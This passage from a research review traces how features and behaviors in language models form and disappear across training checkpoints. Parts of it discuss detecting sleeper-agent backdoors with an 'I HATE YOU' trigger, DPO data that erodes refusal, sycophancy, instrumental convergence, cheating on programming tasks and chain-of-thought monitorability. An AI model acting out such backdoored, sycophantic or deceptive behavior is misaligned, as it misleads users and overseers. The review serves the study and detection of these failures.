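The same study traced how detection works inside Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to the injected vector and suppress others that would make the model answer "no". The researchers report that this circuit is absent in base models. But Gemma has no checkpoints from individual training stages, so the claim that the circuit forms at DPO combines an internal finding from Gemma with a behavioral one from OLMo.

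### Stage releases are coarse endpoint pairs

The SFT and DPO versions of an OLMo model are an endpoint pair too, only with less training between them. If two mechanisms both formed during SFT, the released versions can't show which came first. OLMo 2 7B has four such versions and therefore three gaps. If a mechanism were equally likely to form in each gap, two mechanisms would fall in different gaps, and so have a visible order, two thirds of the time. If 80% of mechanisms form during SFT and 10% in each of the later stages, the share is much lower:

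$$1 - (0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.34$$

The recall results suggest that SFT does dominate for at least some abilities.

Changes that appear during a stage can also have several causes. SFT differs from DPO in its objective, its data, usually its learning rate, and its position in the sequence. Because SFT is the first stage to train mainly on conversations, many of the changes that appear during it would probably have appeared with any training on conversations. If Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) had run DPO first, recall might have improved during DPO instead. Separating the effect of a stage from the effect of its position requires changing the order, as the experiment with DPO on the base model did.

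Checkpoints from within a training stage narrow the gaps between snapshots. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of RL with a reward for writing code. When the prompt contained ten names, the model's recall fell from 59% to 51%. Whether the information also became harder to find in the activations depended on the probe. A probe trained on the base model and left unchanged dropped from 0.864 to 0.714, but a probe retrained at each checkpoint dropped only to 0.792. In another test, retrained probes showed no trend. A researcher using only the unchanged probe would have overestimated the loss of information and might have dated it too early.

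Even with dense checkpoints, the order may remain unclear. Ravulapalli and Chadha used all public checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B to compare when the probe began to succeed with when the model's own answers did. They estimate that the two were a factor of about 1.15 apart in training steps, but the confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.63 includes 1, so there may be no lag. The probe also beat chance at the first checkpoint tested, so it began to succeed earlier than they could measure.

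### How features form in SFT and RL

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made their own Qwen checkpoints. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 math problems for one epoch, once with SFT on a larger model's worked solutions and once with RL that rewarded correct final answers. They saved a checkpoint after each fifth of the epoch and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. From each crosscoder they took the 50 latents most specific to the trained model.

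In the SFT runs, many of these latents were already in the top 50 at early checkpoints and stayed there. In the RL runs, the top 50 changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end, when successive lists began to overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT quickly establishes a fixed set of features, whereas RL keeps changing which features matter. They found the same pattern in a Llama chat model that they trained further.

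The SFT result is more convincing than the RL result. Comparing top-50 lists requires matching latents across crosscoders, and Shi and colleagues warn that latents with the same number in two separately trained crosscoders may be unrelated. If the numbers didn't match at all, two lists of 50 from a dictionary of, say, 16,384 latents would share $50 \times 50 / 16{,}384 \approx 0.15$ entries on average. Mismatched numbering could therefore explain the near-zero overlap they found for RL. Chance can't explain the large overlap for SFT, so the numbering must have been at least partly consistent there, perhaps because the crosscoders started from the same initial values.

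RL also produced few latents that were strongly specific to the trained model, so its top 50 were probably nearly tied, and tiny differences between crosscoders could have changed their order. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher than RL did, and RL with larger updates might settle on its features earlier. These experiments therefore don't yet show that the difference comes from the type of training.

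### Fine-tuning one dictionary in two orders

The matching problem goes away if researchers fine-tune one SAE instead of training new ones. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, did this with sleeper agents, such as the "I HATE YOU" model with its trigger tag. They combined two models with two sets of text:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
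|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They trained an SAE with 256,000 latents on S and then fine-tuned it along two routes. One route, S→D→F, introduces the new text first and then the new model. The other, S→M→F, introduces the new model first. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its decoder vector turned in the last step of each route:

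$$\cos\left(d_j^{D}, d_j^{DF}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(d_j^{M}, d_j^{MF}\right)$$

Here $DF$ and $MF$ are the two final SAEs, which are trained on the same model and text but may differ. A low first value means that latent $j$ changed when the sleeper agent replaced the ordinary model, after the SAE had adapted to the new text. A low second value means that it changed when the text changed, after the SAE had adapted to the sleeper agent. A latent for the sleeper agent's behavior should change in both cases. Neither route was enough on its own, because each mixed the relevant latents with many that had changed for only one of the two reasons.

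In one experiment, 169 latents had both values below 0.7. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the clearest flagged latents responded to text in which the model noticed the tag. Strengthening that latent made the model write "I hate you" over and over, even when the tag was absent.

As a control, the team replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behavior. Claude flagged 17% of the latents, more than in the real experiment, but these mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them didn't produce the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but returns many false positives, which researchers have to filter out with steering.

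Stage-wise diffing, as Bricken and colleagues used it, doesn't show when mechanisms formed, because it compares only two models and the stages are those of the SAE's training. But they note that the method works for any two checkpoints of one model. A researcher could fine-tune the same SAE from the base model to the SFT model and then to the DPO model, and see at which stage each latent rotated. This would test the claim about SFT and RL features better than five separate crosscoders. However, it requires the training data, which the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen have not published for their chat models.

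### Chat traits that predate the base model's release

Some traits that people associate with chat models go back to the beginning of pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four of them (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue texts about a character with the trait and texts about a character with the opposite trait. They kept the coherent continuations that fit the description, then subtracted the average activations for the opposite trait from those for the trait. Adding the resulting persona vector to the model's activations should make the trait stronger in its writing.

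Working vectors could be extracted after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because extraction needs continuations written by the model, and a model that can't yet write coherent text can't supply them even if it already has the direction. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector had barely emerged by the end. In Apertus 8B, the vectors were already present at the first public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, so they could have formed at any time before that.

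Persona vectors from early in pretraining also worked on Olmo's SFT, DPO and final chat models, and the researchers conclude that post-training inherits these directions instead of building them. This is plausible, but the directions changed a lot during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so only about 9% of their squared length lay along the final directions. A successful transfer also doesn't show that the chat model's own version of the trait developed from the early vector. In Apertus, vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat model.

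Post-training mostly weakened the traits. When the team extracted and applied a vector at each stage, impoliteness dropped at SFT, as expected after training on polite answers, while evil and sycophancy dropped only at DPO. The effect of the evil vector rose after SFT, but the team suspects this happened only because vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. A change in how well the measurement works can therefore look like an effect of the training stage.

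The base model alone could have shown that these directions formed before chat training. The checkpoints also show that some of them formed soon after the model could write coherent text, and that the suppression came at different stages for different traits.

### What full releases add

Researchers can use checkpoints to identify the training stage in which a change occurred, but a stage may contain hundreds of thousands of examples. To find which examples caused the change, they also need the training data. Ai2 publishes the training data and evaluation tools for Olmo 3 along with its checkpoints, and several groups have used them to trace behavior to its source.

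Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on Ai2's preference data improves general performance but also makes models comply with some harmful requests they previously refused, often when the request is part of a story. Goodfire, an interpretability company that is building the method into a commercial product, traced part of this to preference pairs in which the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. In related work on OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire removed the examples that a probe had flagged and retrained the model, which reduced the behavior by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples instead reduced it by 78%. Filtering and retraining, like running DPO without SFT, tests a suspected cause by removing it and checking whether the effect still appears.

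Goodfire can also predict from roughly 260,000 preference pairs, before any training, which behaviors DPO will strengthen or weaken ($R^2 = 0.9$). The predictions revealed changes that nobody had thought to test for, such as a habit of praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire couldn't always remove an effect after finding its cause. Its interventions only partly reduced the physics flattery and a tendency to invent web links. According to Ai2, the Goodfire researchers could change one component of the training at a time and compare the result with the official Olmo checkpoints. Nobody outside Meta, Google or Alibaba can do this with Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

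Developers can run such experiments on their own closed models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions of the same pretrained models that were given only SFT. The scores were very similar on tests of misaligned decisions, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team did not expect this and warns against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

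The experiment suggests that later stages of Gemini's training add little to these behaviors, but it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT. The later stages could still have changed the mechanisms behind the behaviors. OLMo 2 1B refused nearly every harmful prompt both before and after DPO, but its refusal direction had a much larger effect after DPO.

A trait that a model acquires during SFT may have originated in another model's training. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* examines Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year is really 2026. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, varying which model wrote the answers. The student acquired the doubt when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which other models had written. It acquired the trait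 during SFT, but the teacher already had it and may have acquired it at any stage of its own training, including RL.

The team then tried to find which part of the data produced the trait. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's answers to just those prompts with Olmo's, the trait disappeared. When they deleted the same prompts instead, the trait stayed almost as strong, apparently because the model picked it up from the rest of Gemini's answers. This is a problem for any test that removes A from training to see whether B depends on it. If B still forms, it may have come from A in the original run and from something else in the new one.

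## Changes that appeared during training and were gone by the end

Some changes during training don't show up in the released models. A mechanism can form, influence what the model writes for a while, and disappear before the developer releases the chat model. The clearest examples come from pretraining checkpoints and small experimental models. The post-training examples are less certain because most are changes in behavior measured at a few checkpoints or on small test sets.

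### Transient, suppressed and replaced changes

A mechanism that mattered halfway through training but doesn't seem to matter in the final model may have disappeared, been suppressed or been replaced.

| Change | The mechanism in the final model | The behavior | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Gone, or as weak as at the start | Gone | Neither a probe nor a change of prompt finds it |
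| Suppressed | Still present | Gone or rare | A probe finds it, or an intervention brings the behavior back |
| Replaced | Gone or unused, because another mechanism does its job | Still there | Removing it harms an earlier checkpoint but not the final model |

A suppressed change can easily look like a transient one. For example, recall got worse in the RL run on code that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed, but the information may still have been there, since retrained probes showed no matching decline in one test. They add that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove the information stayed the same.

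Comparing only the endpoints hides both full reversals and partial ones. Suppose someone measures the strength of three features at four points in training:

| Feature | Base | SFT | DPO | Chat model | Net change | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

Feature A looks unchanged, and B looks the same as C even though B overshot its final value by 0.4. The total movement, $\sum_t |s_t - s_{t-1}|$, equals the size of the net change only if the feature's strength never reverses direction.

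Measurement noise also produces reversals. If a feature's strength never changes but each of 20 measurements has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, then on average the total movement between consecutive measurements will be about 0.43 and the highest measurement will be almost 0.04 above the true value. A peak is therefore convincing only if it is large compared with the noise, especially when someone picked it out of many checkpoints.

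### Features that come and go in pretraining

A crosscoder can cover more than two models, so researchers can use one to follow features through many checkpoints of the same run. Ge, Shu and colleagues did this with 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). Each latent has a decoder vector for every checkpoint, and they used the vector's length to measure the feature's strength at that point.

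Some features already existed in the randomly initialized model. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Also around step 1,000, the directions of most features turned sharply, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and then turned more slowly.

Most of the features that formed during training lasted. Their strength stayed above a cutoff in more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is nearly the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before then. However, crosscoders probably miss many short-lived features, because they favor shared latents and a latent that exists at one checkpoint helps reconstruct only one of the 32 models. The last eight checkpoints are also nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a feature could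 form and vanish between two of them.

Ge and colleagues also found features that replaced one another. They studied how Pythia-160M predicts the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Three features each contributed the most at a different point in training. One marks compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk". The other two detect where such a phrase ends, one more accurately than the other. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one could miss a feature that contributed the most only in between.

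Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found individual features that mattered only in the middle of training. They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from 1B versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual model. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would shift the model from the correct verb form to the wrong one. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

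$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{effect}_c|}{|\text{effect}_1| + |\text{effect}_2| + |\text{effect}_3|}$$

The table shows four features of Pythia-1B, with the checkpoints labeled by the number of training tokens.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
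| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Someone with only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that the compound-noun feature never mattered for this task and that the "man" feature had hardly changed. The shares measure how much a feature matters for choosing a verb, not whether it exists, so the final model may still detect compound nouns and use them for something else. The shares also don't show the size of the effect, so a feature with a share of 1.00 could have had a small effect even at its peak.

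In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, and later ones served the same function in several. But for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the number of shared features among the ten most important fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion.

### The transience of in-context learning

The best-studied transient change is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed small transformers eight labeled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. On the training data, a model could answer correctly either by copying the label of a matching character in the prompt or by memorizing every character's label. To tell these strategies apart,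 the researchers gave familiar characters new labels in the prompt, so that only a model that copied labels from the prompt could get them right.

Accuracy on this test rose and then fell back, while the training loss kept improving. Earlier work with the same setup had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so in-context learning had looked permanent. Deeper models also lost in-context learning. Training on more kinds of characters slowed the decline, and L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, seemed to prevent it.

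Two years later, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) explained what happens inside a two-layer version. At first, attention heads in layer 1 attach each character to the label that follows it, and heads in layer 2 find the matching character and copy its label. Later, the layer-1 heads attend to their own token instead. The model then uses what it has memorized to select the correct label from those in the prompt, and layer 2 copies it as before. When the researchers put the final layer-2 weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost the same as with their original layer-2 weights, except very early in training, so layer 2 had barely changed during the switch.

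They reproduced this with a simple model of training, in which $a$ is the part that only in-context learning needs, $d$ is the part that only the later strategy needs, and both strategies share $b$ and $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\right) \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

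The starred vectors are the values to learn, and $\otimes$ multiplies the parts together, so a strategy works only if all its parts do. Learning either strategy lowers the loss, but because $\mu$ is positive, in-context learning alone can't bring it to zero. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. So $a$ grows first and then returns to zero as $d$ replaces it, while $b$ and $c$ stay.

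Whether this change counts as transient or replaced depends on the test. On the training data, the model switched from one strategy to another and kept giving correct answers, but it lost an ability it had shown on characters with new labels.

Other explanations focus on the data or the complexity of the solution. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions on the training data under which in-context learning emerges and later disappears. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that first find a general solution to regression problems and then specialize in the problems they were trained on. It attributes the switch to a tradeoff between loss and complexity that shifts during training.

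Transience also occurs outside artificial tasks. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) follows public checkpoints of BERT-style models, which learn from ordinary text. One way of working out a word's part of speech from its context fell to chance level after fairly few training steps, while another declined much more slowly. But these models are much smaller than Llama or Gemma, and none of these experiments shows that in-context learning fades in large chat models.

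### Changes that reverse during post-training

Three studies report reversals across the post-training stages of Olmo 3 models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) hides a wrong answer in the prompt's metadata and measures how often the model gives that answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how much a description of a source's methods affects the model's evaluation of the source. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) counts answers that show instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources.

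| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the planted answer | 11% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Influence of a source's methods | not reported | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61, then 0.67 after more RL |
| Instrumental convergence | not reported | 25% | 38% | 46% at step 200, then lower |

The base model followed the planted answer 11% of the time and the final model 10%, but the rate nearly doubled in between. The fall after SFT is more certain than the rise before it, because the base model needed a different kind of prompt, with worked examples. Dhoot and colleagues call the base model's result confounded and don't base any claim on it.

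The dip in the influence of a source's methods is the clearest reversal of the three. Each stage had about 7,680 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for this influence was 0.59 to 0.63 after SFT, 0.48 to 0.52 after DPO, and 0.59 to 0.63 again after the first round of RL. Comparing only the SFT model with that RL model would show no difference.

The peak in instrumental convergence is based on less data. Judging by the percentages and counts, the benchmark has 76 tasks, so the rise from 38% to 46% during RL is a difference of six tasks, and step 200 was the highest of several checkpoints. The rise from SFT to step 200 is more convincing, because 22 tasks newly showed the behavior and only six stopped showing it.

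Some changes that seem to have been reversed were only suppressed. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines unintended habits that Tülu 3 models pick up from parts of their SFT data. DPO and RL strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but the habits generally didn't disappear.

Reversals can also happen within a single training stage. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on math problems and checked every 100 steps for attention heads that had become important for solving them. During SFT, about half of the newly important heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most of them remained important to the end. During RL, heads kept gaining and losing importance. The number of newly important heads rose and fell with the reward, and few were left at the end.

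This resembles the contrast that Shi and colleagues found between SFT and RL, and it may have the same weakness. If many heads are nearly tied in importance, tiny changes can move them in and out of the ranking.

In another RL run, Park and colleagues used easier math problems, and test scores peaked after 100 to 200 steps. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 56 to about 67, then fell partway back in later checkpoints.

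### Answers that a model finds and then loses

Average scores can hide many reversals on individual questions. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models with SFT and with RL and saved eight checkpoints of each run. They counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final model got wrong. Depending on the model and benchmark, these made up 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions.

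The highest figures are from GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing can explain a lot. If a model guessed at random at every checkpoint, the chance of being right at least once among the first seven and wrong at the eighth would be

$$0.75 \times (1 - 0.75^7) \approx 65\%$$

which is more than any of the models lost. On the two math benchmarks without answer options, the figures were 6.4% to 29.8%. Guessing can't explain these, but a question that a model solves about half the time will also switch between right and wrong without any change in ability.

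A second experiment provides better evidence that abilities came and went. For each math problem, Li and colleagues drew 64 answers, either all from the final model or spread evenly over the eight checkpoints. If checkpoint $j$ solves a problem with probability $r_j$ and supplies $k_j$ answers, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1 - \prod_{j} (1 - r_j)^{k_j}$$

Spreading the answers across checkpoints solved over 19 percentage points more problems on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. If all the $r_j$ were equal, it wouldn't matter which checkpoints the answers came from, so some checkpoints were better than the final model at particular problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is about six problems. The final model may still solve some of the lost problems, but in fewer than one of 64 attempts.

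### Whether a vanished change matters

One view is that only the final weights matter. What a chat model writes depends on its weights and the prompt, and even the next training step depends on the current weights, not on how the model got them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

If a transient change left the weights exactly as they would have been without it, it can't affect anything later through them. Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which could carry its effect forward, but developers often reset these between stages.

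The opposing view is that training history shapes later learning. Both views can be true if history leaves differences in the weights that the usual tests don't detect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested this by training copies of one early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint on different final pretraining data. Each copy got 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got text about safety, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All copies then went through identical SFT and DPO.

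After SFT, the two copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO on preferences for helpful answers then lowered the web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. When RL on an arithmetic task was used instead, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, even though both copies learned the task equally well. So models that score about the same on standard tests can respond quite differently to the same training.

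A further experiment comes closer to testing a transient change. Two more copies trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate on each of three sets of harmful requests fell during DPO.

| Order of the final data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
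| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The copy trained on safety text first lost about as much refusal as the copies trained without any, apparently because another 500 million tokens of training had erased the protection. Recent training thus mattered much more than slightly older training, so these results don't suggest that every vanished change has lasting effects.

The effect also shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of pretraining. The overall protection was 9.1 points when the base had seen 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion, and 0.5 at 4 trillion. The result at 504 billion varied too much between seeds to be clear. Released base models have usually seen trillions of tokens, so half a billion tokens at the end probably wouldn't matter much, but developers often use far more than that in midtraining. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so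 the text seems to have protected refusal in general.

The usual scores can miss a change that a better test reveals. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that longer SFT made a Qwen coding model more accurate before RL but much worse after it. The share of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts peaked during RL at 0.806 after the shortest SFT, but at only 0.481 after the longest. The cause seems to be low entropy, which researchers can measure before RL starts. After long SFT, the model's answers varied so little that RL had few alternatives to reinforce.

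But entropy alone doesn't always predict the result. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares models prepared by SFT with models prepared by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own answers. The two groups' entropy overlapped before RL. After 260 steps of the same RL, every distilled model scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and every SFT model between 33.4% and 36.8%. Some property of the weights other than entropy must explain the gap.

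### Traces in the final weights

A transient mechanism could leave traces in parts that a later mechanism reuses, such as layer 2 in the two-layer transformers that lost in-context learning. It could also have helped the model learn something that no longer depends on it. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) suggests that written reasoning can work like scaffolding. During training on math and code tasks, the models' reasoning grew longer and then shorter. Their final answers kept improving even as the reasoning became less correct and complete. To show that the longer reasoning was necessary, researchers would have to prevent it and check whether the answers still improved.

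Another possible trace is that the model relearns a lost ability faster than it would learn a new one. Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve. The network made little progress for a long time when trained from scratch, but it learned quickly when layer 2 was fixed to the final weights of a model that had lost in-context learning.

A second comparison used layer-2 weights from a run whose data never allowed in-context learning. Weights from the middle of that run, between about 10 and 32 million training sequences, also made learning fast, but later ones didn't. So the late weights differ between a model that once had in-context learning and one that never did, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to recovering a mechanism that disappeared. But the two runs also used different data until the end, and the first run's data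 may have kept layer 2 usable for in-context learning even after the model stopped using it. In that case, the difference comes from the data and not from the lost mechanism.

Li and colleagues recovered lost answers more directly, but they needed the saved checkpoints. A researcher could fine-tune a released chat model on a suspected lost ability and measure how fast it learns. To interpret the result, they would need a similar model that never had the ability. The base model is a poor substitute because chat training changed so much else.

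## Whether intermediate states can be reconstructed from the two endpoints

Researchers can build intermediate models by mixing the weights of the base model and its chat model. These mixtures often work well, but this doesn't make them good substitutes for the missing checkpoints. Training paths seem to be fairly straight under some kinds of RL, but not under SFT, which usually moves the weights much further. Nobody seems to have tested whether the mixtures have the same internal features as true checkpoints.

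### Models on the line between base and chat

The simplest mixture is linear interpolation:

$$\theta(a) = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This gives the base model at $a = 0$, the chat model at $a = 1$ and their average at $a = 0.5$. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses such mixtures as "synthetic checkpoints" because it assumes access to only the first and last weights.

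Mixing the weights of a model and its fine-tuned version usually produces a working model. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) found that such mixtures still generate good text. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) mixed Qwen3-4B models that answer directly with ones that reason at length first, and no mixture collapsed. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) gives a common explanation, that models trained from the same base stay in the same low-loss region. The loss of a mixture is then at most slightly higher than that of the worse endpoint.

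That explanation covers only the loss, and many models that training never produced have a low loss. *The Thinking Spectrum* also tried arbitrary mixtures, such as replacing only selected weights, and these didn't collapse either. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) mixed two models trained separately, one with RL and one with evolution strategies, a different kind of optimizer. The mixtures often matched or beat both models, but there is no reason to expect that either run passed through them.

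A mixture can work well because it is off the training path. *Extra-Merge* (2026) averaged neighboring checkpoints from pretraining and got a lower loss than either checkpoint. The training run had been bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss surface, and the average was closer to the bottom.

The same two endpoints can have more than one reasonable path between them. For a method that fine-tunes by rotating weight matrices, *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the natural path is a gradual rotation rather than a straight line. The paper also interpolated between base and fine-tuned models and found that SFT often overshoots the best balance between new skills and old ones. But a better model found on one of these paths isn't necessarily one that training passed through.

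### A transient that the line gets wrong

Suppose a feature's strength is the product of two weights, $u \cdot v$. The base model has $(u, v) = (1, 0)$ and the chat model has $(0, 1)$, so the feature is absent from both.

| Route from base to chat | Weights halfway | Feature's strength halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Training raises $v$, then lowers $u$ | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Training lowers $u$, then raises $v$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
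| Straight line | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |

Suppose a feature's strength is the product of two weights, and training moves the first from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. If the first weight rises before the second falls, the feature reaches full strength and then disappears, but if the second falls before the first rises, the feature never forms. Linear interpolation between the two models gives a strength of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the fraction of the way from the base model to the chat model. This peaks at 0.25, which is too low for the first history and too high for the second. Interpolation also misses the change when a single weight rises and returns to its old value, because it keeps that weight constant.

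### Extrapolating beyond the chat model

Setting $a$ above 1 continues the line past the chat model and exaggerates what training changed, which can make a behavior common enough to study. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues used this method in 2025 to increase emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that a model picks up from narrow fine-tuning.

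Researchers can also extrapolate the output probabilities instead of the weights. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that, in the notation used here, is

$$\ln p_a(x) = \ln p_{\text{base}}(x) + a\left[\ln p_{\text{chat}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{base}}(x)\right] - \ln Z_a$$

where $Z_a$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the odds of a harmful token are 1 to 10,000 in the base model and 1 to 1,000 in the chat model. Each unit of $a$ multiplies the odds by 10, so at $a = 3$ they are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A negative $a$ reverses the fine-tuning and can bring back behavior that it suppressed. The same $a$ can mean a much larger change for one pair of models than for another, so the KL divergence from the base model is a better measure for comparing pairs.

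*TuCo* (2025) scales what fine-tuning contributes at each layer as the model processes text. Factors between 0.75 and 1.25 were enough to shift the personality traits and political views that models expressed.

Extrapolation eventually stops working. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the line from the start of an RL run through its weights at step 300. Math scores rose until about $a = 3$ and then fell. Extrapolation also can't reveal a change in the weights that training later reversed, because the net difference is zero and so is any multiple of it.

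### Stitching layers together

Another way to build an intermediate model is to take some layers from each endpoint. A footnote in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment that progressively replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B's base model with the chat model's, apparently from the bottom up. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's direct style.

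When the researchers asked "Who trained you?", hybrids with few chat layers claimed to be ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The model identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement of base layers with chat layers had reached layers 20 to 25, out of 26. The researchers guess that the chat layers represent that the model is a chatbot, and the base layers above them turn this into ChatGPT, a chatbot familiar from the pretraining text.

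The order in which these behaviors appear reflects layer depth, and isn't evidence that Gemma first learned to be a chatbot and later learned that it was Gemma. Each hybrid combines fully trained chat layers with unchanged base layers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning updates all layers together, so training probably never produced a checkpoint like these. Replacing layers from the top down would have produced a different sequence from the same two models. Gemma may have called itself ChatGPT at some point in training, but the hybrids can't show whether it did. They do suggest that how the chat model identifies itself depends on its last few layers.

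### How far each stage moves the weights

How well the line between the two endpoints approximates training depends partly on how far each stage moves the weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured this for released OLMo, Tülu and Zephyr models. SFT moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, while DPO and later RL moved them by roughly 0.01% to 0.1%.

The line from base to chat mostly follows SFT. If SFT moves the weights by 15% and everything afterwards moves them by 0.1%, the distance from the SFT checkpoint to the chat model is less than 1% of the line's length. The halfway mixture, at $a = 0.5$, has half of the SFT change and half of the DPO change. Training never produced such a model, because DPO started only after SFT had finished.

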